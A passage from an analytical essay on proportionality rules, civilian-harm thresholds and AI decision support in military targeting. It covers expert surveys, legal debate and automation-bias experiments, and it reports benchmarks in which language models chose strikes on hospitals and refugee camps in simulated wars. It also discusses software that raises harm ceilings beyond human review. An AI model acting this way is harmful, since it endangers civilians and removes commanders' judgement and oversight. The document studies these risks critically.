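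They proposed that a group's judgements count as reasonably reliable if the middle half of its answers spans no more than the median answer. None of the four national groups of experts met this standard for either target. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with a ratio of 1.15 for the headquarters. American officers did worst on the same target. The middle half of their answers spanned 950 deaths, 5.43 times their median, while the middle half of the Israeli officers' answers spanned 83. The cut-off of 1 is a convention, and a slightly looser one would have let the non-American academics pass, but the American officers would fail almost any standard.

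The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, an English-language account of the research, emphasises that Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. The officers were surveyed several years before October 2023, so their answers don't show what they would accept now.

### How much the disagreement proves

Asking experts for a maximum makes some disagreements look more important than they are. If the attack on the headquarters would kill 30 civilians, about three-quarters or more of the officers who named a number would approve it, even though their maximums range from 30 into the hundreds. If it would kill 1,000, most would refuse. The experts disagree most about attacks with death tolls between these two. At 100 deaths, most of the academics who named a number would approve, while at least half of the officers would refuse.

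Part of the disagreement may be about facts rather than values. Mordechai Kremnitzer, a legal scholar who replied to the report, suggests that participants differed in how much advantage they expected from each attack, as well as in their moral views and their reading of a vague rule. Their expectations could differ because, in the scenarios, nobody could predict how much the attack would help to win the war. An officer who expected the loss of the headquarters to end the invasion within days could reasonably accept more deaths than one who expected B's generals to move to another bunker. Better forecasts might reduce this kind of disagreement, but not disagreement between officers who expect the same advantage and value it differently.

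Participants also answered alone, whereas a real commander has a lawyer, a staff and rules of engagement. These should make different commanders' decisions more alike, though a commander may also be exhausted and short of time. The researchers asked each person about each target only once, so the experiment does not show whether an officer would give the same number a week later.

The evidence that irrelevant details influence judgements is weaker than the evidence of disagreement. Some participants read that the attack would kill about 30 people, some read that it had already happened, and the order of the two targets varied. Statman and colleagues report that such details influenced academics and the public but not officers. In their appendix, however, none of these effects is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The officers' apparent resistance is therefore a weak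 argument for leaving the judgement to them.

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016) reports an earlier experiment in which 331 lawyers and legal academics judged the proportionality of targeted killings of suspected terrorists. Their judgements also changed with facts that the law treats as relevant. Experts can thus agree on which facts should raise or lower the acceptable harm while disagreeing widely about how much harm is acceptable.

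Statman and colleagues conclude that civilians cannot rely on the proportionality rule for adequate protection, even when both sides try to obey it. They also conclude that experts who cannot agree before an attack are poor judges of it afterwards. Two of the researchers nevertheless think abolishing the rule would be hasty, because experts do recognise extreme cases and officers under threat need a reason to stop and think about civilians. They want courts to convict for excessive harm only rarely. They also suggest that a state might refuse doubtful attacks in wars that do not threaten its existence, which resembles Haque's presumption.

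De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan doubt in *In Bello Proportionality* (2022) that experts who disagree so widely can give practical guidance. They propose approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person who acts. A program that copied commanders' numbers would not take their character into account.

Amichai Cohen, a professor of law who also replied to the 2019 report, thinks the researchers expect the wrong thing from the rule. In his view, its vagueness is deliberate, and it protects civilians mainly by obliging commanders to gather intelligence, plan carefully, give warnings and investigate afterwards. He says that international courts have convicted people under the rule only when they had not taken every precaution, and never for excessive harm alone. If he is right, disagreement about the maximum matters less than it seems to. But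 a commander who has taken every precaution would still not know whether the remaining expected deaths are excessive, which is the question a harm ceiling is meant to settle.

### Language models in a simulated air war

Most tests of language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, have measured something other than excessiveness. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1 in simulated air conflicts. In each simulation, one model played all six imaginary countries for 14 turns. Each turn, the model chose three actions for each country from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Each model completed 30 simulations, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

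Five of the possible strikes hit purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Five more hit "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power stations, which may be lawful targets if they serve the enemy's forces. Drinkall gave each of these ten strikes a fixed number of expected deaths, averaged from three past attacks on similar places: 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. He calls this number a "simulated NCV", after the former American threshold, but it is a harm score, and he gave the models no limit that they had to obey.

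| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | 95% confidence interval | Simulations with any civilian strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 2.03 to 4.91 | About two-thirds |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | 0.41 to 2.59 | About one-third |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 0.11 to 1.69 | About one-sixth |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference in strike counts between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically reliable. Gemini-2.5's results also varied widely between runs. It chose no civilian targets in about 25 of its 30 simulations, and all 27 of its civilian strikes occurred in the other five or so. Someone who had watched ten runs without a civilian strike could easily have concluded that the model never attacks civilians.

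The average harm score of the civilian and dual-use strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Each kind of target had a fixed score, so the average rose only because the models shifted to more harmful targets. If a program learned its threshold from these choices, the threshold would be about two-thirds higher using the late turns than using the early ones, even though no one had decided that the war had become more important.

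None of this measures proportionality. Bombing a hospital that serves no military purpose, for example, violates the rule of distinction, not proportionality. The score also leaves out strikes on military targets, so destroying an air base beside a housing estate does not affect it. Because the score is an average per strike, a model that bombs ten bridges, with 50 expected deaths in total, scores 5, while a model that bombs a single railway station, with 30 expected deaths, scores 30.

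Drinkall acknowledges that the set-up probably influenced the results. Half of the listed actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack. Because the same model played every country, an aggressive model also faced aggressive opponents. He does not claim to know the correct choices and had no human players for comparison, so the results cannot show whether officers would have done better choosing from the same list. AI companies have since replaced all three models with more capable ones.

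### Newer tests and their answer keys

Two benchmarks from 2026 have answer keys. One of them, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026), gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American military law, rules of engagement and ethics regulations. In one question, a unit finds a target whose destruction would bring a significant military advantage and would probably cause 15 civilian casualties. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can therefore answer correctly without indicating whether 15 casualties are excessive.

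This is a reasonable test of whether a model can answer questions about the rule correctly, and most can. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at 95.4 per cent, and the weakest model scored 81.1 per cent. But GPT-4o also attacked civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but they show that a model can answer correctly about a rule and still break it in a simulated war. Experts also did well on the abstract rule but disagreed when they had to apply it.

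The answer key is dependable partly because Johns and colleagues left out disputed questions. They accepted only answers that followed unambiguously from the official text and removed any question on which reviewers disagreed. This is sound practice for an examination, but it excludes the attacks that a shifting threshold would affect most.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real decisions by testing what nine models recommend in 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Two experts in military law annotated each scenario. The main legal measure is how often a model's recommendation complied with a legal constraint. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92 per cent of cases, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on equipment in the field, complied in 31 per cent. Performance fell when the researchers compressed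 models to fit weaker hardware or withheld information, and models broke fewer rules when they wrote out their reasoning first.

These results suggest that conclusions drawn from LLaMA-3.1 do not apply to stronger models, though the two studies measure different things. The compliance score also combines proportionality with constraints such as the protection of cultural sites, on which the right answer is often clearer. If ten of every hundred constraints concerned proportionality, a model that got only two of those ten right but all the others right would still score 92 per cent. Li and colleagues note that advanced models made mistakes about proportionality.

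In the 2020 experiment, about half the officers would approve an attack close to their median and half would refuse it, so two officers picked at random would agree about half the time. This also raises the question of what counts as a mistake. Two annotators with similar training may agree more often without being right. The answer key is much more reliable in clear cases, where almost every expert gives the same answer.

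### No agreed answers to learn from

The experts' disagreement weakens the argument that human judgement reliably protects civilians. If one colonel would stop at 30 deaths and another at 200, the lives of the people near the headquarters depend on who is on duty. Anyone who makes this argument has to explain why that is acceptable, and combat experience does not seem to narrow the gap. The disagreement does not affect Schwarz and Renic's claim that people owe human judgement to those they may kill, because that claim does not depend on commanders agreeing.

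The same disagreement makes it hard to build an automated replacement. Zając doubted that experts could supply enough correctly decided cases to train a program, and the officers' answers about the headquarters give very different results depending on how they are combined. Their median was 50 deaths, but their mean was 11,448, which a single answer of about one million could produce. A designer would choose the median, but the published ratio implies a median of about 175 for the American officers alone, so a program trained only on their answers would allow more than three times as many deaths as one trained on answers from both armies. Sulitzeanu-Kenan told the Israel Democracy Institute that the researchers had hoped experts would supply the missing exchange rate between military value and civilian deaths, "but they couldn't".

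A simple program would apply its designer's chosen limit identically every time, and people could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy. Suppose the right limit for some type of target is 40 deaths. Commanders whose personal limits range from 10 to 100 will wrongly refuse some attacks and wrongly approve others. A program with a limit of 80 will wrongly approve every attack expected to cause between 41 and 80 deaths, in every sector, for as long as it runs. Software does have the advantage that investigators could find and correct a uniform error more easily than a hundred different ones, but only if they have some independent reason to think that 80 is too high.

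Language models may not even be consistent. Drinkall's runs differed although they used the same model and opening scenario. These runs cannot be compared directly with the officers' answers, because they measure variation within one model rather than differences between people. A fair comparison would put the headquarters and air base cases to the same officers and the same models several times each. None of the three benchmarks includes a question about the largest number of deaths a model would accept.

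Even without knowing the right number, testers can check whether a program allows more harm for the headquarters than for the air base, and whether its limit stays the same when they change only an irrelevant detail. Drinkall made the second kind of check by changing only the setting of the war, and Gemini-2.5 chose 82 per cent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea. Testers can also include attacks that nearly every expert would refuse. A program that fails such checks is unfit to set a limit, but one that passes them may still set it too high. The officers, too, responded to the target's value but disagreed about the number.

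As with Arkin's simulated drone, good results would not show how a program performs in war, where its information about the target may be wrong and an enemy may be trying to deceive it. The survey participants and models are judging an imaginary headquarters, so nobody dies if they misjudge it.

To get better answers, Kremnitzer suggests that commanders, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges hold mock trials of different kinds of attack. Because courts have decided so few cases, the rulings could serve in place of case law. He would also ask decision-makers what loss among their own civilians they would think justified if the enemy stood to gain a similar advantage. The mock-trial rulings would come with reasons, unlike numbers typed into a questionnaire, but they would depend on who sat on the panel. American and Israeli officers answered so differently that panels in the two countries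 might well arrive at different limits for the same headquarters, and the treaty does not specify which limit a programmer should use.

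## Whether approving a software recommendation counts as judgement

Experts cannot supply agreed answers for a program to learn from, so one compromise is to have software make a recommendation and an officer approve or reject it. This preserves human judgement only if the approval is itself a judgement. An officer who approves fifty strikes in a shift may have weighed each of them, or may have accepted the program's recommendations without weighing them.

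### What an officer needs in order to judge

An approval counts as judgement if the officer has the relevant information about civilian harm and military advantage, enough time to consider it, the competence to understand it, and real power to refuse.

Devitt (2022), who writes about responsibility in human-AI teams, reaches similar requirements by asking when somebody deserves blame for harm to civilians. To deserve blame, the person must know the situation, be able to intervene and be free to choose. Someone with poor information does not deserve blame, unless they kept themselves ignorant. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a related point in September 2026 at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US Congress. According to Military Times, she said that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, and that the person who makes the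 final decision may lack the information, time or ability to challenge a recommendation.

Judgement need not take long. The hearing opened with the case of Nick Ellison, an American squad leader who came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison probably had only seconds, but he could see the man's face, he knew how to read it, and he had the authority to stop his soldiers from shooting.

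A competent officer knows what a casualty estimate leaves out. An officer who does not know that the American casualty method ignored pedestrians and passing drivers would misread its estimate for a busy street. The officer must also be able to refuse a recommendation in practice. If officers have to justify every refusal in writing but can approve with one click, they are discouraged from refusing even though the rules allow it. A low refusal rate by itself is weak evidence of this, because careful staff may have dropped the weak cases before the officer saw them.

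In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) proposes a minimum standard that helps check whether these conditions made any difference. Anyone who explains and justifies the outcome of a strike should be able to point to human judgement as a key part of the explanation. If the officer would have approved any target the program recommended, the program's recommendation explains the outcome and the officer's approval adds nothing to that explanation.

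### Three officers and a warehouse

In a hypothetical case, fighters store mortar shells in a warehouse, and the approval threshold is ten expected civilian deaths. A program estimates that a strike would kill four civilians. That figure is an average. The strike has an 80 per cent chance of killing only a watchman and a 20 per cent chance of killing sixteen people, because displaced families sometimes sleep in the warehouse (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 16 = 4).

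One officer sees a green box with the words "below threshold". He has twenty years of experience, half an hour to spare and full authority to refuse, but he does not know how many people may die or why. He cannot compare their deaths with the value of destroying the shells, so his approval is not a judgement about whether the deaths would be excessive. He could make that judgement if he read the file behind the box. Unless he does, he will not notice an automated adjustment. If software had raised the threshold from three deaths to ten overnight, the box would have changed from red to green although nothing at the warehouse had changed.

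Another officer sees both possibilities and the time of the last surveillance flight. She can ask for a drone to watch the doors that evening, or wait until the families leave in the morning. If she also knows what destroying the shells would achieve, she has what she needs to judge. But she saw the harm estimate before she thought about the military advantage. Because an estimate of four looks small beside a threshold of ten, she may persuade herself that the shells matter enough to justify the strike.

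A third officer assesses the advantage before the program displays any number. He writes that destroying the shells would stop the bombardment of a river crossing for about two days, and that he would accept at most three deaths to achieve this. When the program then estimates four deaths, he must either refuse or record what changed his mind. His written assessment is better evidence of independent judgement because he could not have fitted it to the estimate. He may still exaggerate the advantage of an attack he already favours, as Haque says commanders tend to do. He also needs to see the uncertainty in the estimate, because a limit of three deaths does not settle whether to accept a one-in-five chance of sixteen.

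The same conditions apply to a general who approves a new threshold. Suppose a program recommends raising the limit from five deaths to nine, and that last month colonels had to refer 30 proposed strikes that were each expected to kill between six and nine people, 220 in total. A general who studies those 30 cases can judge whether colonels should approve such strikes alone. If she sees only "recommended value: nine" and signs, she has approved the change without judging it.

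### Verdicts and information

Legal scholars distinguish software that recommends a verdict on proportionality from software that supplies information for a person's own verdict. The first might report that an attack is 87 per cent likely to be proportionate, while the second might report how many people are in a building.

The legal objection to recommended verdicts draws on the usual arguments about context, common units and moral understanding, and on the fact that a model only compares a new attack with past examples. An officer who receives the model's verdict is also likely to check it for mistakes instead of weighing the deaths, and may find none even if the verdict is wrong.

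Commanders already receive recommendations from military lawyers, and nobody concludes that the commanders have stopped exercising judgement. But a commander can ask the lawyer for reasons and dispute those reasons. A language model can also give reasons on request, though the commander then needs some way to tell whether the recommendation was based on them.

Software that reports a strike as "below threshold" falls between the two kinds. Strictly, it supplies information, because it compares an estimate with a limit. But if the staff treats the message as clearance to attack, as Gersten described for the early NCV, the message serves as a verdict on proportionality, even though the comparison leaves out military advantage.

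Programs that only supply information can still shape the decision. Suppose ten civilians are in a compound, six of them men with rifles, in a district where farmers carry rifles. A model trained on past strikes may have learned to classify armed men of a certain age as fighters, so it reports only four civilians. The officer sees a plausible number but not the assumption behind it. Devitt describes a medical program that made a comparable error during the Covid pandemic. Its training scans included patients who were lying down, who were more likely to be seriously ill, so the program learned to predict serious illness from a patient's position.

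Davidovic thinks the problem becomes much worse when armies use language-model agents to combine battlefield data. Such an agent can divide an order into smaller tasks, direct sensors, interpret conflicting reports and draw on its record of earlier missions. In one of her examples, an agent has recorded that tree shade once altered the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle, so it may proceed with less certainty the next time. Similar inferences could change a civilian count. If two cameras each show five people entering a house by different doors, an agent might count them as the same five, and the officer would see an estimate of five without learning that there could be ten.

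She concludes that using such agents to combine data or manage battle in lethal operations is incompatible with human judgement, though she admits that it is unclear how far armies have adopted them. Her conclusion seems too strong, because human analysts make many similar choices that no commander hears about. She is more persuasive about scale, since an agent may make far more of these choices than any person could check as they happen, and a second program that checked them would have to interpret the data too. But the officer does not need to check every choice. If her display reads "five people, or ten if these are separate groups", she can make the important one herself.

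### Anchoring, deference and drift

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that several scholars, including Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo, warn that decision support can turn officers into passive recipients of a program's output. Legal critics of numerical targeting connect this deference with two other effects: numbers may anchor an officer's judgement, and officers may gradually accept more harm. The evidence for these three claims differs a good deal.

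Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. An officer who starts with an estimate of four deaths may adjust too little when new intelligence suggests twelve. A threshold can have the same effect by making any figure below it seem moderate. Psychologists have demonstrated anchoring in many experiments, but applying it to casualty thresholds is an inference. Researchers could test this inference by telling half of a group of officers that the threshold is five and the other half that it is fifty, then asking them all for the most deaths they would accept for a given target.

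The claim about drift rests on inference alone. The critics reason that targeting is a cycle, so the harm commanders approve now influences the estimates and proposals staffs prepare later. If officers regularly approve strikes expected to kill eight people, a proposal for ten no longer stands out. This is plausible, but limits also fall, as when Israel tightened its rules within weeks of loosening them. Drift is a more serious risk when software learns a threshold from past approvals, because increases in that threshold are hard to correct.

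Records of estimates, limits and actual deaths over several years could show whether drift occurs. According to Military Times, the Defense Department's inspector general reported in May 2026 that funding had ended for a platform to manage civilian-harm data and that the department had lost or reassigned staff who worked on the problem.

The critics also fear that officers will lose the skill of judging for themselves. They cite a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after using AI support. Doctors can at least learn from a later test that they missed a tumour, but officers get no such correction when they misjudge whether civilian harm is excessive.

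### Experiments on deference

Deference has been easier to study than anchoring or drift, because researchers can give people wrong advice and count how many follow it. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly obscured aircraft. After their first answer, they usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or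 still in testing.

Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for those with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these percentages do not measure error.

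They also assumed that ordinary adults could stand in for military personnel on this task. The later study casts doubt on this assumption. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide.

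Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of rounds with AI advice (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 per cent for the public (143 of 1,592). These totals appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

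The cadets were clearly harder to mislead, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cadets' training was the reason. The cadets were all at one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and had taken the test three years earlier, before chatbots became common.

They also see it as a good sign that cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the source of the advice had been extensively tested. That response is normally sensible, but in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. An officer might similarly trust a casualty model whose makers had tested it on a different kind of city.

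Kahn and colleagues report that both groups also failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds. This figure is hard to interpret. The advice was right about half the time, so 45 per cent of all rounds would be roughly nine-tenths of the rounds with correct advice. The share is probably so high because it includes rounds in which people's first answer was already right and they had no reason to switch.

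These experiments may understate deference in targeting for two reasons. First, participants always gave their own answer before they saw the advice, much like the officer who assesses the advantage first, whereas many real systems show the recommendation at the start. No comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiments did not measure how much the order matters. Second, the advice was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people wrongly defer to automation more often when it is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers may therefore check a wrong casualty estimate less carefully if the model has been right for weeks.

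The experiments also did not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because no system alerts them to it. People would make this error if a model failed to detect the families in the warehouse and nobody else looked. Every aircraft was either friendly or hostile, but the cadets could not have used a guide to determine whether four deaths were excessive. The results are therefore most relevant to officers who check an estimate or an identification, and much less relevant to officers who approve a verdict on proportionality.

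### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Kahn and colleagues, citing Bloomberg, report that US Central Command made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data and uses image recognition to help identify targets. The system brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (CNN, May 2026) that tools such as Anthropic's Claude also searched the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. None of these accounts describes software setting or changing a limit on civilian harm.

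Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions". If this is accurate, humans gave the final approval, but his statement does not show what they saw, how long they had or how often they refused. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA told the September hearing that compressed decisions make it hard to find out whether anyone exercised meaningful judgement before a strike.

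The pace of the attacks gives some reason for concern. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who ran Central Command until 2025, said that the system built there could handle more than a thousand targets a day and that his successor was using it against Iran. A thousand a day is one every 86 seconds. If twenty officers shared the approvals around the clock, each would have about 29 minutes per target, which might be enough for a fixed and well-studied site. If two officers shared them, each would have under three minutes. The number of people who approved strikes therefore matters as much as the software's speed, and Kurilla did not give it.

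On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials say at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. US military investigators said American forces had probably carried out the strike. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Lyngaas wrote in May that it was not yet clear whether AI was involved, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings by the September hearing.

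Gary Corn, a lawyer who used to work for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs (not the Geoffrey Corn who wrote about the NCV), told CNN that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. Whether it was reasonable depends partly on what the commander could have checked. A Pentagon official told CNN that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of AI. Devitt warns that this arrangement can put a conscientious officer in an impossible position, because the public will want to punish the person who approved the strike even if the system gave them little chance to decide otherwise.

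Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, stressed at the hearing that people make important choices before any software runs. If commanders decide that a certain level of civilian harm is acceptable, he said, the machine works within limits that humans have set. This describes a fixed threshold fairly, but it fits a program that adjusts the threshold less well, because the commanders may never have considered the level of harm the program ends up allowing.

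### Civilians whom people would miss

Feldstein also cautioned against blaming AI for every error. Software can help verify intelligence and detect changes in images, which might have helped in Minab. The school there stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that it had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Whether or not AI contributed to the strike, a program that compared old and new images might have flagged the wall, and a web search might have found the school's website.

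Few staffs could repeat such checks by hand for a thousand targets a day. An officer who refuses all software help may therefore know less about the people near a target, and so judge worse. Devitt, who is mainly concerned with the dangers, agrees that well-designed teams of people and AI could make it easier to protect civilians. She adds that this depends on what engineers teach the software to recognise. If they work mostly on classifying tanks and launchers and little on schools and clinics, the software will be much better at finding targets than civilians.

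People can also ignore software that is right. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified it as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that information and relied on their own mistaken judgement. The crew had the power to overrule the software but were too stressed to use that power well.

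## What current law and state policy require of people

An officer who approves a recommendation without weighing it still has legal duties, and so do the people who gave him the software. But no treaty mentions civilian-harm thresholds or programs that change them, so lawyers must rely on rules that states wrote in 1977 for human staffs. They disagree about whether those rules prohibit machines from making legal assessments or only require people to be accountable for the results.

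### Those who plan or decide

Article 57(2)(a) of the 1977 Protocol places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria thought these words could realistically bind only the higher levels of command. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) finds that state practice now mostly rejects this restriction. The British military manual, for example, applies the duties to anyone who has any discretion over how to carry out the attack, from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative.

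A colonel who approves strikes has the same discretion and legal duty whatever his approval threshold. But if software raises the threshold, a general who might have stopped an excessive strike no longer reviews it.

The general's position is less clear, because she neither planned nor decided upon such a strike. Article 57(1) imposes a broader duty to take constant care to spare civilians in the conduct of military operations. Deciding which strikes a senior officer reviews is arguably part of conducting operations. If so, a general could breach the duty without seeing any of the targets if she lets a program remove her from the process and never checks the results. The article does not specify how closely she would have to watch the program.

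The state is responsible for an unlawful strike by its armed forces, whichever program they used. Convicting the colonel of a war crime is much harder, because the Rome Statute requires proof that he knew the harm would be clearly excessive. He may not have known if the program gave him an estimate that was far too low.

### The duty to cancel

Article 57(2)(b) provides that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" once it becomes apparent that it is disproportionate, but does not specify who must stop it. William Boothby, a specialist in weapons law whom Sari quotes, considers Article 57(2) "agnostic" about whether a human or something else takes the precautions. The Protocol deals separately with attacks already under way because, as a 1973 commentary on the draft pointed out, the planners' observations might prove partly wrong or circumstances might have changed since.

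Software can help with the duty in Article 57(2)(b) to cancel or suspend an attack. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area looking for enemy radars, automatically breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, according to its manufacturer. A weapon that broke off its attack when a bus entered the blast radius would serve the article's purpose more directly.

A shifting ceiling could have the opposite effect. Suppose an aircrew is flying to a target with an estimate of three deaths and a harm ceiling of five. New pictures raise the estimate to eight, but a program has meanwhile raised the ceiling to ten because the target now seems more important. The crew's display warns them only when the estimate passes the ceiling, so no warning appears. The legal duty depends on whether eight deaths are excessive, which the crew never had reason to consider. They could plausibly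 argue that no excessive harm had become apparent to them, but the commander who chose that display would have a much weaker excuse.

### May a machine make the legal assessment?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and that these determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes", though it accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks. Because an autonomous weapon chooses its targets after activation, the ICRC concludes that people must finish the legal assessment before they activate it. They must consider every strike the weapon might make, wherever and for as long as it operates. The ICRC wants limits on the types of target, the area and the duration, since nobody could make such an assessment without them.

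On this view, a commander might lawfully give a weapon a fixed ceiling for an hour over an empty desert. A program that raised the ceiling during that hour would make a decision that the law reserves for people, unless the commander had already assessed the attacks that the higher ceiling would allow. An approval threshold is different because an officer still assesses each strike, so the ICRC's objection would apply only if the officer left that assessment to the software.

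Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that the law assumes a decision-maker who has the training, information, time and procedures needed to judge. Because AI can undermine each of these, the group wants an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states adopt safeguards. It also argues that attackers cannot use haste they created as an excuse, so an army that chooses software to speed up its attacks cannot claim that it had no time to check for civilians.

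Other lawyers think people can meet their legal duties in advance through a system's settings. Marco Sassòli, a scholar of the law of war, agrees that its rules address human beings. But he thinks planners may be far from the attack in time and place, as long as they define the parameters by which the robot attacks and make sure it has the information to apply them. Similarly, a taxpayer may use software to meet her obligations under tax law, but she remains responsible for the errors. Unlike tax law, however, the proportionality rule doesn't provide a formula for software to apply.

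In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), Captain Megan Ezekannagha, an American artillery officer and law student writing in a personal capacity, applies a similar idea to fire against enemy guns. Commanders already issue guidance that fixes the response for each type of target, and she argues that they can build it into targeting software while remaining responsible for proportionality. But she says that if operators cannot edit or override the software's fire commands, the system is in effect making the proportionality determination, even if a person formally authorises the attack.

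A program that selects a ceiling from a commander's list, or computes one from her rule, meets Sassòli's condition because she has defined the parameters. But when a program learns a ceiling from past approvals, nobody has defined the parameter that determines whether the attack goes ahead. It would stretch the condition a long way to say that the commander defined it by defining the learning procedure, since she could not say before the attack how many deaths the ceiling would allow. Even Sassòli's permissive reading therefore gives little support to a weapon that itself applies a learned ceiling.

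### From verifying a target to weighing the harm

Sari challenges the ICRC by drawing on a different duty, the duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful. He divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether that kind of object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. For example, even if everyone agrees that rocket launchers are lawful targets, the shape on the sensor could still be a lorry.

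When a weapon searches for its own targets, nobody can complete the last part of this process before activation, because there is no particular object to check yet. If only people may make legal assessments, and they must finish them before activation, no such weapon could be lawful. A few scholars accept this conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari therefore thinks the ban on delegating these assessments must be dropped. In his view, the test should be whether a machine can do its part of the work to the standard the law sets for people.

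His point about timing also applies to proportionality, as he argues, because nobody can assess the expected harm or the military advantage without knowing the actual target and its surroundings. He concludes that the proportionality rule applies only once the weapon has chosen a target. This is also a problem for those who rely on settings, because a ceiling that a commander chose on Monday cannot by itself complete the assessment of a tank that the weapon finds beside a clinic on Wednesday.

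Sari sees three possible solutions. The weapon can send what it has found to a person, who then decides, though this slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, but he reports near universal agreement that present AI cannot make the contextual and value-based judgements involved. Or it can break off the attack whenever civilians are at risk, which makes it much less useful. Zając's low fixed ceiling on civilian harm for each class of target might be a fourth, though Sari would presumably reply that the commander still does not know whether the particular tank is working.

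The rest of his argument applies less well to judgements about excessive harm. A Harpy can confirm from a radar's transmissions that it is hostile, but if the radar stands on the roof of a block of flats, the signal contains no information about the families below. Even if the weapon could count them, it would still need a value for the radar to weigh against the harm to them. Testers could not check that value as they can check an identification, because experts do not agree on how much harm is excessive.

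The treaty's wording supports the same conclusion. Attackers must do everything "feasible" to verify a target, and Sari relies on that word to argue that a capable machine may do all the verification if human checking would take so long that the military advantage was lost. The duty not to launch a disproportionate attack has no such qualification. The need for speed may limit what an attacker can learn about civilians beforehand, but it does not permit an attack expected to cause excessive harm.

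Sari's second example comes closest to automated adjustment. It is modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb that uses learned images to recognise targets. He writes that if such a weapon changed its own target profiles or the certainty it required, it would blur the line between applying a legal category and remaking it. A program that changes its own harm ceiling crosses the same line with more serious consequences, because it changes how many civilians may die, not only what counts as a launcher.

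Sari's analysis is about weapons that find their own targets, so it doesn't directly apply to a colonel who approves a strike on a known warehouse. The colonel can assess that target himself before he decides, and the analysis gives no reason to let software replace him.

### Reviewing the weapon

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded governments in March that this review is already a legal obligation, not just good practice. Article 36 does not bind the United States, which reviews its weapons under its own policy.

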